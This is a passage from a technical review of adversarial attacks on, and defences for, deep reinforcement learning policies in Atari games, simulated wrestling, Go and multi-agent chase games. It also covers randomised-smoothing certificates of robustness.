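Zhao and colleagues studied an attacker that knows neither the victim's network nor its training algorithm and cannot use the training environment. The attacker watches 500 episodes of play and trains a network to imitate the victim's choices. This network predicted 97 per cent of a DQN policy's actions in Pong and 86 per cent in Space Invaders. The attacker then uses the imitating network to compute FGSM or PGD perturbations and adds them to the victim's newest frame.

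Zhao and colleagues compared these perturbations with random Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length. The computed perturbations changed the victim's action more often than the noise did in Cartpole, but they lowered the score hardly more than noise in Cartpole, Pong and Space Invaders. A length of 0.8 was enough to defeat the Pong policy, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over one frame, these lengths correspond to about 2.4 and 12 grey levels per pixel.

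They concluded that every study of this kind should include random noise as a baseline, which seems right. They also suggested that earlier attacks had barely beaten noise, but their evidence for this is weaker because their perturbations came from an imitation of the victim and probably lost strength in transfer. The white-box perturbations at ε = 0.001 had a Euclidean length of at most 0.17 across all four frames and still halved many returns. But Huang and colleagues included no noise baseline, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from the choice of direction.

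The baseline matters even more when one of the policies has a memory. Like the running average, a memory can remove much of the noise that varies independently between frames. A recurrent policy could do better than a memoryless one under an attack no more effective than noise, yet have no resistance to a competent attacker. Testing both policies with noise of the same size would reveal this.

Zhao and colleagues also trained imitations that predict ten actions ahead, which allowed the attacker to target a later action in what they call a time-bomb attack. One altered frame makes the victim act differently, which changes the course of the game and therefore the victim's action several steps later. This can happen even if the victim does not remember the frame, so a delayed effect alone does not show that an attack has corrupted a hidden state.

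### Working out which states are possible

An agent with a memory can do more than average its observations. It can work out which true states fit everything it has observed. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* gives a procedure for this that requires the budget ε and the rules of the environment, but not the attacker's strategy. The belief is a set M of possible states, without probabilities:

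1. After the first report, M contains every state within ε of it.
2. After each action, the agent replaces M with all the states that could follow from some state in M.
3. When the next report arrives, the agent removes from M every state more than ε away from it.

Suppose a robot moves one square to the right at each step along a numbered corridor, and an attacker can misreport its position by up to 2 squares. When the robot is on squares 7, 8 and 9, the attacker reports 5, 8 and 11.

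| Report | Possible before the report | Possible after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any square | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 11 | 7, 8, 9 | 9 |

After three reports, two of them false, the robot can determine its exact location. Unlike the belief of the driver with the lane sensor, the set M does not depend on error rates that an attacker could change. It contains the true state as long as the attacker stays within ε.

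An attacker can still keep the set of possible positions from shrinking by making every report wrong by the same amount in the same direction. If the reports are 5, 6 and 7, each is off by 2, and five squares remain possible at every step. The agent can narrow down its position only when the errors are inconsistent.

The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case over the set:

action = the a that maximises min over s in M of Q(s, a)

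Its training uses the same rule against a simulated attacker. A smaller M leaves fewer bad cases to guard against, so the agent can act less cautiously.

Computing the set M exactly is infeasible when states are continuous and have many dimensions. For such tasks, the paper's BP-DQN algorithm instead uses predictions from a recurrent network called PF-LSTM as M. The network keeps several weighted estimates of the hidden state, updates them after each action and observation, and converts each one into a predicted true state. It learns from runs in which both the agent and the attacker act at random.

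The paper tested BP-DQN on a continuous grid where the agent looks for gold and must avoid a bomb, not on Atari. Its tests include all four combinations of using history or not and choosing for the worst case or not. These are the returns under a PGD attack with ε = 0.5:

| Agent | Uses history | Chooses for the worst case | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No | −53 ± 86 |
| DQN acting on one inferred state | Yes | No | 46 ± 134 |
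| BP-DQN with random nearby states as M | No | Yes | −71 ± 91 |
| BP-DQN | Yes | Yes | 176 ± 16 |

The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of memory, because both use an ordinary DQN policy and only the second adds inference from past reports. The gain is about 99 points. If each figure is an average over ten episodes, its standard error is about 50, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The gain from the third row to the fourth is much larger, but the agent in the third row was trained with inferred states and tested without them, which may have made it perform unusually badly.

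The attack may also have been weak. BP-DQN scored 163 without an attack, 165 under PGD with ε = 0.1 and 176 with ε = 0.5. A larger budget that does no extra damage is a warning sign of masked gradients. MinBest, another gradient attack, which makes the victim's preferred action less likely, did reduce the return to 114 at the larger budget. An attacker that manipulates the agent's belief would test this defence properly, but the paper leaves open how to build one.

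### Cleaning up a single frame

For Atari, the same paper uses a different algorithm, DP-DQN, which does not need the agent's history. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by gradually removing noise. The model trains on frames from games without an attacker. During play, DP-DQN adds a small amount of noise to the frame it receives, removes noise over several steps, and repeats this to obtain a set of cleaned frames. It then chooses the action whose worst-case value over that set is highest. DP-DQN also cleans the true frames during training, so the policy learns from the kind of image it will see during play.

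Diffusion-based denoising works because a bounded change to every pixel almost never produces a valid game screen. The diffusion model moves the image back towards the kind of screens it was trained on, and the nearest of those is usually the true one.

The table gives scores under PA-AD, the attack that combines a director and an actor. SA-DQN is DQN with a smoothness penalty, and WocaR-DQN adds an estimate of the worst-case return. The DP-DQN scores are from its slower version, which uses a standard diffusion model.

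| Game | Policy | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −18.2 | −19 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 18.7 | −20 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | 19.7 | −21 |
| Pong | DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.8 |

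DP-DQN's score barely dropped at any attack budget, although it was trained only with ε = 1/255. The smoothness methods did as well or better on Pong at small budgets but collapsed at the largest. WocaR-DQN's score on Freeway rose from 12.3 to 21.6 as the attack got stronger, because under large perturbations the policy always moved forward, which is enough to score about 21. A Freeway score near 21 therefore doesn't show that a policy uses its observations.

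Nearly all of DP-DQN's robustness comes from cleaning the observed frames. On Pong at the largest perturbation budget, an ordinary DQN policy given cleaned frames scored 18.8, and the full method scored 19.3. A policy that chose actions for the worst case without cleaning scored −21. A policy therefore does not need memory to resist large pixel perturbations, at least when they look nothing like the game.

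DP-DQN's near-perfect scores call for some caution, because its random noise and repeated cleaning could make an attacker's gradients unreliable, as PixelDefend's cleaning did. An attack that ignored the cleaning, or computed poor gradients through it, would overstate DP-DQN's robustness.

According to the paper, combining history with cleaning is necessary only against an attacker who changes both a frame's meaning and its pixels. Two of its researchers later helped build an attack that changes a frame's meaning.

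### False frames that look real

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, an attack that uses a diffusion model to generate false frames. SHIFT has no budget ε, but its frames should look real and fit with the frames before them. Xiaolin Sun led this work and the work on DP-DQN; a different Sun led the work on PA-AD.

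The attacker starts from random noise and removes it in five steps. The diffusion model, which has trained on ordinary play, steers each step towards a frame that could follow the last four frames and actions. Two corrections then change the picture. The first lowers the value, in the true state s, of the action that the victim will take when it sees the false frame s̃:

s̃ ← s̃ − Γ · ∇Q(s, π(s̃))

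The gradient is with respect to the false frame, and Γ sets the strength of the correction. The second correction keeps the frame realistic using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal frames, which reproduces abnormal ones badly. The attacker adjusts the frame to reduce the reproduction error. Raising Γ changes more of the victim's actions but makes the frames less realistic.

The two versions of SHIFT differ in which past frames they try to match. SHIFT-O uses the true past frames. In Freeway, it can add a car that isn't there, so that the chicken waits unnecessarily. The rest of the image stays close to the true frame, but an object may appear or vanish abruptly, so the image isn't fully consistent with earlier frames.

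SHIFT-I uses the false frames that the victim has already seen, and builds an imaginary game from them. The road ahead may look clear for several frames while a real car stands in front of the chicken. This false history is consistent in itself but drifts away from reality, and a single true frame could expose it. (Other attacks aim to be statistically undetectable, but Sun and colleagues say that these do not scale to images.)

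Sun and colleagues checked whether the false frames were consistent by measuring how far brightness has to move across the screen between one false frame and the next. In Freeway, this distance, in thousandths, was 0.84 for SHIFT-I and 0.89 for SHIFT-O, compared with 0.81 for PGD at ε = 1/255 and 1.63 at ε = 15/255. This is a weak test of consistency, because rotating every frame by one degree gives 0.80 and the measure does not check whether objects move as the game allows.

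The attack defeated or badly damaged every defence tested. The table gives scores under SHIFT-O and then SHIFT-I, with an attack at every step. The DMBP defence uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame from the history of reported frames.

| Game | DQN without an attack | DQN | SA-DQN | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 / −21 | −21 / −20.8 | −20.6 / −21 | −14 / −20.6 |
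| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22 / 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 0 / 0 | 480 / 0 | 220 / 0 | 240 / 0 |

In Freeway, a policy that ignores the screen and always moves forward scores about 21. DP-DQN and DMBP did about as well as this policy under SHIFT-O, so their scores are little evidence that the defences worked. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN did much worse than this policy.

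DP-DQN kept a score of 29 on Freeway under PA-AD at ε = 15/255. SHIFT does not refute that result, because its attack works under different constraints. It shows that large pixel noise was an easy case for a defence that recognises game screens. Such a defence has nothing to remove when the false frame already looks like a real screen.

In this comparison, the share of actions changed was again a poor guide to how much an attack lowered the score. On Freeway, rotating the frames by one degree changed 26.9 per cent of DP-DQN's actions and left its score at 27.2. SHIFT-O changed fewer actions, 22.8 per cent, but reduced the score to 21.8.

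SHIFT can also limit its attacks to moments when the gap between the victim's best and worst actions is largest. When SHIFT-O attacked 15 per cent of the steps in Pong, DMBP's score fell from 21 to −0.6, even though most of the frames in its history were true. The corresponding tests of SHIFT-I are less informative about rare attacks, because SHIFT-I keeps showing frames from its imaginary game between attacks.

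Even these scores may overestimate how robust the defences are, because SHIFT, like earlier gradient attacks, relies on the victim's ordinary Q-function. A learned attacker that planned a whole sequence of realistic frames could presumably do more harm.

### How much of this isolates recurrence

None of these Atari experiments isolates the effect of memory. Huang and colleagues tested only feedforward policies, Russo and Proutiere report only DQN results for Pong, and DP-DQN cleans one frame at a time. Zhao and colleagues compared training algorithms, not policies with and without memory. The experiment that came closest used inference from history in a grid environment.

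In the SHIFT experiments, the defences use the observation history. DMBP scored higher than DP-DQN under SHIFT-O in all four games, but the margin was large only in Pong. The difference may not come from their use of history, because the defences also differ in other ways and it isn't clear that they use history differently. Sun and colleagues describe both as history-based and give both a history of four frames, although the original DP-DQN used only the current frame.

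Pong may also be a poor test of memory's value. The victims in the SHIFT experiments received a single frame instead of a stack, yet the undefended DQN policy won every game 21–0 without an attack. A policy can evidently beat the built-in opponent without seeing which way the ball is moving. The exact values for 12 decisions of Freeway remain better evidence of memory's value. There, the attacker replaced one real screen with another, much as SHIFT tries to do in full games.

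SHIFT is worth testing on a recurrent policy, because in theory a longer memory could either help or hurt. The attacker matches each false frame to only the last four, so a policy with a longer memory might detect a contradiction with an earlier frame. But SHIFT-I's false frames are consistent with one another, like the reports of 5, 6 and 7 in the corridor, and a policy that relies on its memory could become more confident in the imaginary game the longer it lasts.

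Testing with the one-pixel attack on Pong would take less compute. The attack needs no gradients, so gradient masking could not protect the victim. Its attacker chooses from eight changes and learned to defeat DQN in about 500 episodes, so it would be feasible to train a separate attacker, with access to any hidden state, against each of many DQN and DRQN policies.

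## Contests with an opponent in the same environment

An attacker often can't alter a policy's observations directly but can still act where the policy will see it. Other drivers, for example, can affect what an autonomous car's camera records but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*). Attackers of this kind have beaten strong policies in Go and in simulated sports, where most of the victim policies had an LSTM.

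### How an opponent becomes part of the hidden state

Let a be the victim's action and c the opponent's. If the opponent follows a fixed memoryless policy μ(c | s), the victim's next state has probability

Tμ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c μ(c | s) T(s′ | s, a, c)

A victim that sees s and trains against this opponent therefore has an ordinary MDP and needs no memory. Memory becomes useful when the opponent might be following any of several policies. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) models an opponent that uses one of n policies and may switch between them at each step with fixed probabilities. The victim sees the state of the game but not which policy is in use, so it has a POMDP with state (s, i), where i is the index of the current policy. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves a similar result for opponents that remember a limited stretch of play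 and pick their strategy at random beforehand. If the opponent is a recurrent network, the state of the victim's POMDP also includes the network's hidden state.

The victim can learn about i from how the game unfolds. Ignoring switches, its belief changes by

new b(i) ∝ b(i) · Σ_c μᵢ(c | s) T(s′ | s, a, c)

Suppose a wrestler thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its opponent is a type that kneels 90 per cent of the time, while ordinary opponents kneel 2 per cent of the time. Seeing the opponent kneel raises the probability that it is the kneeling type to 70 per cent, and a second, independent sighting raises it to 99 per cent. But if the wrestler starts with a probability of zero, the probability stays there however long the opponent kneels. A recurrent policy trained only against ordinary opponents is much like a wrestler that starts at zero.

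Unlike an observation attacker, the opponent changes the state itself, and the victim observes the change accurately. The victim can have accurate beliefs about where everything is but very wrong beliefs about how the opponent will behave. An opponent can also do harm by blocking or tripping the victim, so a defeat alone doesn't show that the victim was misled by its observations.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which neither player sees the full state and each acts on its own history. The agent must choose from a fixed library of policies without knowing how rational its opponent is.

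### Winning by falling over

The standard experiment is in *Adversarial Policies*. Its victims came from earlier work by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, who had trained simulated robots by self-play, in which each robot practises against old versions of its opponent. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. There were four games:

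- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, each of two humanoid robots tries to stay standing until the other falls.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules but four-legged robots.

The researchers froze each victim's weights and trained a new opponent against it with PPO. This adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It had no access to the victim's weights or activations. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

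The table shows the results for the median victim in each humanoid game. The normal opponent is the most successful of those trained by self-play.

| Game | Victim's network | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Memoryless | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | LSTM | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | LSTM | 71% | 63% |

In the first two games, the adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the victim failed without being touched. In Sumo Humans, an adversary that fell over would lose at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One Sumo victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the adversary, but against the most resistant victim the adversary won only 45 per cent of games.

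Strange behaviour alone is not enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. They won 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, where the kicker evidently often misses on its own. The adversary must have found particular positions that the victim handles badly.

The adversary did poorly in Sumo Ants. *Adversarial Policies* attributes this to the opponent influencing fewer values in the victim's observation, 15 for an ant compared with 24 for a humanoid. That fits the pattern in image classifiers, which are more vulnerable when an attacker can change more of the input. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and a comparison of only two bodies can't distinguish between these explanations.

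### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To test whether the adversary wins through the victim's observations, the researchers "masked" the victim by replacing the opponent's position in its observation with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left everything else unchanged. If the adversary were winning by physical interference, the victim should do worse when it can't see the adversary.

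In You Shall Not Pass, preventing the runner from seeing its opponent cut the adversary's win rate from 86 to 1 per cent. It also raised the normal opponent's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent, because the runner could no longer see whom to avoid. An ideal agent facing a fixed opponent never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but this runner lost most of its games against the adversary because it didn't ignore what it saw.

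The policies also form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. Gleave suggests that this cycle may explain why self-play did not remove the weakness, since self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats stronger opponents is better overall.

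*Adversarial Policies* reports a similar trend under masking in the other games, but an independent re-implementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reproduced the result only in You Shall Not Pass. There the masked runner won about 99 per cent of games against the adversary. In the games with LSTM victims, masking did not help. These are the victims' win rates against the adversaries trained on them, according to the re-implementation's tables:

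| Victim | Normal view | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend 1 | 38% | 38% |
| Kick and Defend 2 | 33% | 2% |
| Kick and Defend 3 | 18% | 0.4% |
| Sumo Humans 1 | 37% | 17% |
| Sumo Humans 2 | 60% | 9% |
| Sumo Humans 3 | 29% | 18% |

These figures need some caution because the re-implementation's text puts every masked win rate below 4 per cent, which doesn't match its tables. It attributes the failure to the observations giving the opponent's position relative to the victim. If that value stays fixed, the opponent seems to move with the victim. The re-implementation suggests that the original experiment updated the value as the victim moved, although *Adversarial Policies* describes a static one.

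The victims' memory may have added to the problem. An LSTM victim under a fixed mask receives a long history in which its opponent never moves relative to it. Its training probably included nothing similar, so the mask itself could push the hidden state away from the values it took in training. The masking evidence is strong for the one memoryless victim but disputed for the recurrent ones.

### What the recurrent victims' defeats show

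Ten of the eleven victim policies in *Adversarial Policies* had an LSTM. At least the kickers among them lost more often to the adversary than to a normal opponent, so memory trained by self-play is not a sufficient defence. The adversary won without access to the victim's hidden state, which an optimal attacker would use.

It is harder to say whether memory helped at all, because no game had victims both with and without memory. In You Shall Not Pass, the share of games the opponent failed to win fell by about three quarters, from 53 to 14 per cent. In Kick and Defend it fell by about two thirds, from 20 to 7 per cent. Because one victim is a runner and the other a kicker, the similarity of these drops is little evidence about memory.

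An analysis of the victims' networks also leaves the role of memory unclear. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations against a normal opponent. Under this model, the victim's activations were even less likely against the adversary than against a randomly moving opponent. But the researchers recorded only the feedforward layers, so the analysis doesn't show whether the adversary gradually corrupts an LSTM's hidden state or triggers a bad reaction at each step.

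In principle, a recurrent policy should detect within a second or two that its opponent is lying on the floor, and then run or kick as if alone. It would have to train against such opponents to learn this. *Adversarial Policies* reports the results of such training for the memoryless runner. After another 20 million steps against the adversary, the runner lost only about 10 per cent of games to it but could no longer play well against a normal opponent. When half of the training games were against a normal opponent, the runner kept most of its ordinary skill, and the normal blocker won 57 per cent of games, up from 48.

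The researchers then trained a new adversary against this hardened runner. The adversary won 88 per cent of games, according to the slides accompanying *Adversarial Policies*. It lies down and trips the runner. Although the runner still loses most games, the hardening is some progress because the attack now depends on physical contact and not on confusion alone.

An adversary can succeed in Go even though nothing on the board is hidden. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary chose its moves by searching ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict the replies, so it had more access to its opponent than the robots' adversaries did. It won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, according to the project's page *Adversarial policies in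 Go*. KataGo lacked a correct reply to unfamiliar play, and remembering past positions would not by itself have supplied one.

Repeated training helped only partly. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that after nine rounds in which victim and adversary trained in turn, a newly trained attack still beat the final victim in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Against this attack, extra search during play helped more than the nine rounds of training had at 512 steps.

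### An attacker with partial control of the opponent

The adversaries so far control every move their robot makes. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who has only partly hijacked the other agent. At each step, the agent follows the attacker's policy χ with probability ε and its ordinary policy μ₀ otherwise:

μ(c | s) = (1 − ε) μ₀(c | s) + ε χ(c | s)

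Here ε is a probability, not the size of a change to an observation. At ε = 1 the attacker has full control, as in *Adversarial Policies*.

An independent draw decides who is in control at each step, so the victim cannot use who was in control at the last step to infer who is in control now. If χ and ε are fixed while the victim trains against them, μ is a memoryless policy and the victim has an MDP. Memory would matter more if the attacker seized control for several steps at a time, because who is in control would then be a hidden variable worth tracking, like the current policy of an opponent that switches policies.

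For rewards between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that the attack changes the victim's return by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 this bound is 20,000ε. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one move in 200. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be loose when γ is close to 1. A second, tighter result is that, from the victim's point of view, the probabilities of the next state shift by at most ε in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1, so each step looks nearly normal when ε is low.

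An experiment in RoboSumo, another simulated wrestling game, compared an attacker with partial control (ε = 0.2) to one with full control. The partial attacker changed the distribution of the victim's observations far less. But the two attackers were chosen to have equal win rates, so the comparison doesn't measure how much success an attacker loses by having only partial control.

Their defence is a form of adversarial training with a proof of convergence, which alternating training usually lacks. Liu and colleagues define a victim's exploitability as its worst-case return with the sign reversed:

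Expl(π) = −min over χ of V(π, (1 − ε)μ₀ + εχ)

One version of the method lowers this quantity directly. It alternates between finding the attacker's best reply to the current victim and updating the victim with a single gradient step. Finding a best reply every time takes a lot of computation, so in the second version both sides take single gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger. This keeps the attacker close to its best reply throughout.

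They prove that the average exploitability of all the victims produced during training comes within any chosen δ of the lowest possible value. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ), 1/δ, and a measure of how hard the environment is to explore. In the second version, the victim's learning rate scales as δ⁸ and the attacker's as δ⁴. At δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the attacker's learning rate is 10,000 times the victim's.

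The guarantee covers only policies stored as tables, with a separate probability for every action in every state, and not neural networks. It also assumes that the policies see the state. Treating every possible history as a state would extend the guarantee to victims with memory, but there are again too many histories for this to be practical.

The experiments go beyond the proof. In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, Liu and colleagues could compute exploitability by searching the whole game tree. Training with exact best replies gave the lowest exploitability, and a large enough gap in learning rates came close. In RoboSumo, they instead had to train new attackers against the finished victims. These attackers did worse against the victim trained at two speeds than against victims trained at equal speeds, by self-play, or by a related method called fictitious play. Trained attackers may miss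 the best reply, so the RoboSumo results are more reliable for ranking the methods than for measuring how robust any victim is.

### Attackers that see only part of the environment

An attacker can also have only a partial view of the environment. If it acts alone against a victim with a fixed policy, it faces a POMDP. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies teams of attackers in a chasing game, where the victims are a team of predators and the attacker controls faster prey. It limits the prey's view of the predators in three ways, hiding each predator at random, when it is too far away, or when it is inside a forest.

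SUB-PLAY deals with the missing information by splitting the game into cases according to how many predators are visible and training a separate policy for each. Three predators give four cases, from none visible to all three. During play, each prey counts the predators it can see and uses the matching policy.

Some cases are rare, so their policies have too little training data. If each of three predators is visible with probability 0.75, all three are hidden only 1.6 per cent of the time. SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between cases, more often when the receiving case is rare and the two cases are similar. Under its formula, the policy for no visible predators would receive about four fifths of the experience from steps with one visible predator and a little over half of the experience from steps with three.

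Splitting the game helped only with this sharing. When a quarter of the predators were hidden, the prey was caught in 78 per cent of games after ordinary training of an adversary. Splitting the game without sharing raised this to 83 per cent. Adding the sharing lowered it to 62 per cent, and keeping only the best-performing version of each policy lowered it to 58 per cent.

The next table shows how often three predators caught two prey as more of the view disappeared. DDPG trains each agent separately, while MADDPG, its multi-agent version, shares information between agents during training.

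| Chance that a predator is hidden | Caught, DDPG | Caught, MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 63% |
| 25% | 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 48% | 58% |
| 75% | 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 54% | 64% |

The attacker did only 1 to 5 percentage points worse when it couldn't see the predators at all. Hiding a quarter of them seemed to help it, which Ma and colleagues attribute to simpler inputs. Differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs, which averaging over 1,000 test games doesn't measure.

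Blinding the prey makes little difference because they flee at full speed in different directions to the edge of the map and stay there, which requires hardly any knowledge of where the predators are. The chasing game is therefore a poor test of how much an attacker needs to see, much as Freeway is a poor test of a policy that always moves forward. The strategy is still specific to the predators it targets. Predators that followed simple hand-written rules caught these prey slightly more often than they caught prey that also followed simple rules.

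Ma and colleagues report that, across all their tests, SUB-PLAY reduced the predators' performance to between 52 and 59 per cent of its normal level, depending on how the view was limited. The normal level was measured against prey that move in straight lines until they hit something, so any competent prey would cause part of this drop.

Both sides in these games used feedforward policies, which have no memory, and the predators saw the whole state. A recurrent attacker could remember where a predator was before it disappeared from view, which might matter more in a game where the attacker can't simply run away.

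Later attacks reduce the attacker's access in other ways. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks through an agent that belongs to neither side. The paper criticises earlier attacks that took over one member of a cooperating team, because the team may fail merely from losing a member. In its tests, making one member act at random severely raised the failure rate. Random behaviour is therefore a necessary baseline for these attacks, as random noise is for observation attacks.

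The attacks in two other papers also assume little access but alter the victims' inputs. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) needs only the victims' observations and actions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is designed for attackers who can't collect enough observations and actions to train an imitation of the victim. One of its methods learns to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations.

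An attacker who sees the whole game may still not know the victim's policy. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains a network to imitate the victim and passes what it learns to the adversary. Victims can make this harder by switching between several policies, so that the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. Ma and colleagues tested this defence with pools of predator policies. Switching changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3 per cent when the attacker had trained against the whole pool. When the attacker had trained against only a third of it, the attack lost up to 43 per cent of its effectiveness, although it did slightly better in 4 of 30 set-ups. The protection came from policies the attacker had not trained against, so Ma and colleagues recommend replacing the pool regularly and making its policies more diverse.

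## Guarantees, and attacks that leave no trace in the observations

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attackers, but kept developing stronger ones, such as PA-AD. A certificate is a proven lower bound on a policy's return under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. Calculating it does not involve running an attack, so masked gradients or a badly trained attacker cannot inflate the result.

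Current guarantees hold only for small perturbations. Against larger ones, a victim may have to detect the attack and react, but an attacker can prevent this by sending false observations that look exactly like ordinary ones.

### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

The main method is randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to policies. Their attacker has a single budget B for the whole episode. If p(t) is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

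√(‖p(1)‖² + ‖p(2)‖² + …) ≤ B

in Euclidean distance. It can spread the budget evenly or save it for the moments that matter, such as when the ball in Pong nears the paddle. The certificate takes four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, both in training and in play.
2. Play many episodes without an attacker and record the returns.
3. From the share of episodes that reach a given return, calculate a lower confidence limit q on the probability of reaching it.
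4. Convert q into a guarantee that holds under attack:

probability under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − B/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The guarantee works because the noise masks the perturbation. If B is small compared with σ, the noisy observations look much the same with and without the attack, so the policy can't behave very differently.

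Suppose a policy wins 96.4 per cent of 10,000 noisy games. By a standard inequality, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit is 1.4 percentage points below that, so q = 0.95. If σ = 1 and B = 1, then Φ⁻¹(0.95) − 1 = 0.645. Since Φ(0.645) ≈ 0.74, the policy wins at least 74 per cent of games under any permitted attack. A larger σ allows a larger B for the same B/σ, but the added noise makes the policy play worse. The table is based on the assumption that doubling σ lowers q to 0.80.

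| Budget B | Guaranteed wins, σ = 1 | Guaranteed wins, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 63% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% |

The noisier policy has the better guarantee only at the larger budgets, and it pays for this with 15 points of ordinary performance.

In a game with several possible scores, the same conversion applies to the probability of reaching each score. If a chicken in Freeway crosses at least once with probability 0.95 and twice with probability 0.80, it averages 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75 crossings. At B = σ/2, the two probabilities are guaranteed to be at least 0.87 and 0.63, so the average is at least 1.51.

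### An attacker who reacts to the noise

The proof for classifiers compares two distributions of noisy images, one centred on the true image and one on the altered image. Both are Gaussian with the same spread, so their overlap is easy to calculate.

A policy makes many decisions, and the attacker can learn something from each action about the noise the policy has just received. If the first action reveals that the noise has already pushed the policy towards a mistake, the attacker can choose a second perturbation that exploits this, and otherwise choose a different one. The sequence of noisy observations then no longer follows a Gaussian distribution with a shifted mean, so the proof used for classifiers fails.

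Kumar and colleagues repaired it by showing that an attacker who adapts can do no more harm in the worst case than one who doesn't. They first removed any randomness from the attacker, since some outcome of its random choices must do at least as much harm as the average. They then worked backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything before a given step is fixed, the remaining noise is Gaussian, and the worst-case effect of shifting it depends only on the size of the shift, not its direction. They could therefore merge perturbations of sizes a and b at the last two steps into one of size √(a² + b²) at the earlier step. Repeating this moves the entire budget to the first number in the first observation. An attacker who perturbs only that number isn't adapting to anything, so the classifier formula applies.

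Changing the first number is the worst case over all tasks and policies with the same q, but it is not usually the best attack on a real policy. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which the guarantee is exact, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the task.

For a fixed total budget B, the perturbation allowed per observation shrinks as episodes get longer, because an attacker who perturbs each of H observations by ε uses a total of ε√H. With B = σ, the attacker can use 0.1σ per observation over 100 steps but only about 0.03σ over 1,000. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, so their main test covered a single point, typically about 100 steps.

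On that version of Pong and on Cartpole, the guaranteed return of the smoothed policies was higher than the actual return of undefended policies under attack. When the smoothed policies were attacked, their return was far higher than the certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were too conservative or the attack was too weak.

### Certifying actions one at a time

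Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limited the attacker to a Euclidean change of ε at each step instead of a total for the episode. One of their methods averages the policy's Q-function over noisy copies of the current observation and picks the action with the highest average. Rescale these averages to run from 0 to 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be the two highest. No perturbation smaller than

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(u₁) − Φ⁻¹(u₂)]

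can change the action. With u₁ = 0.70 and u₂ = 0.60, r is about 0.14σ. If u₂ is 0.69, r drops to 0.014σ. Switching between two almost equally good actions costs little return, so a guarantee that no action will ever change is much stricter than a guarantee on the return.

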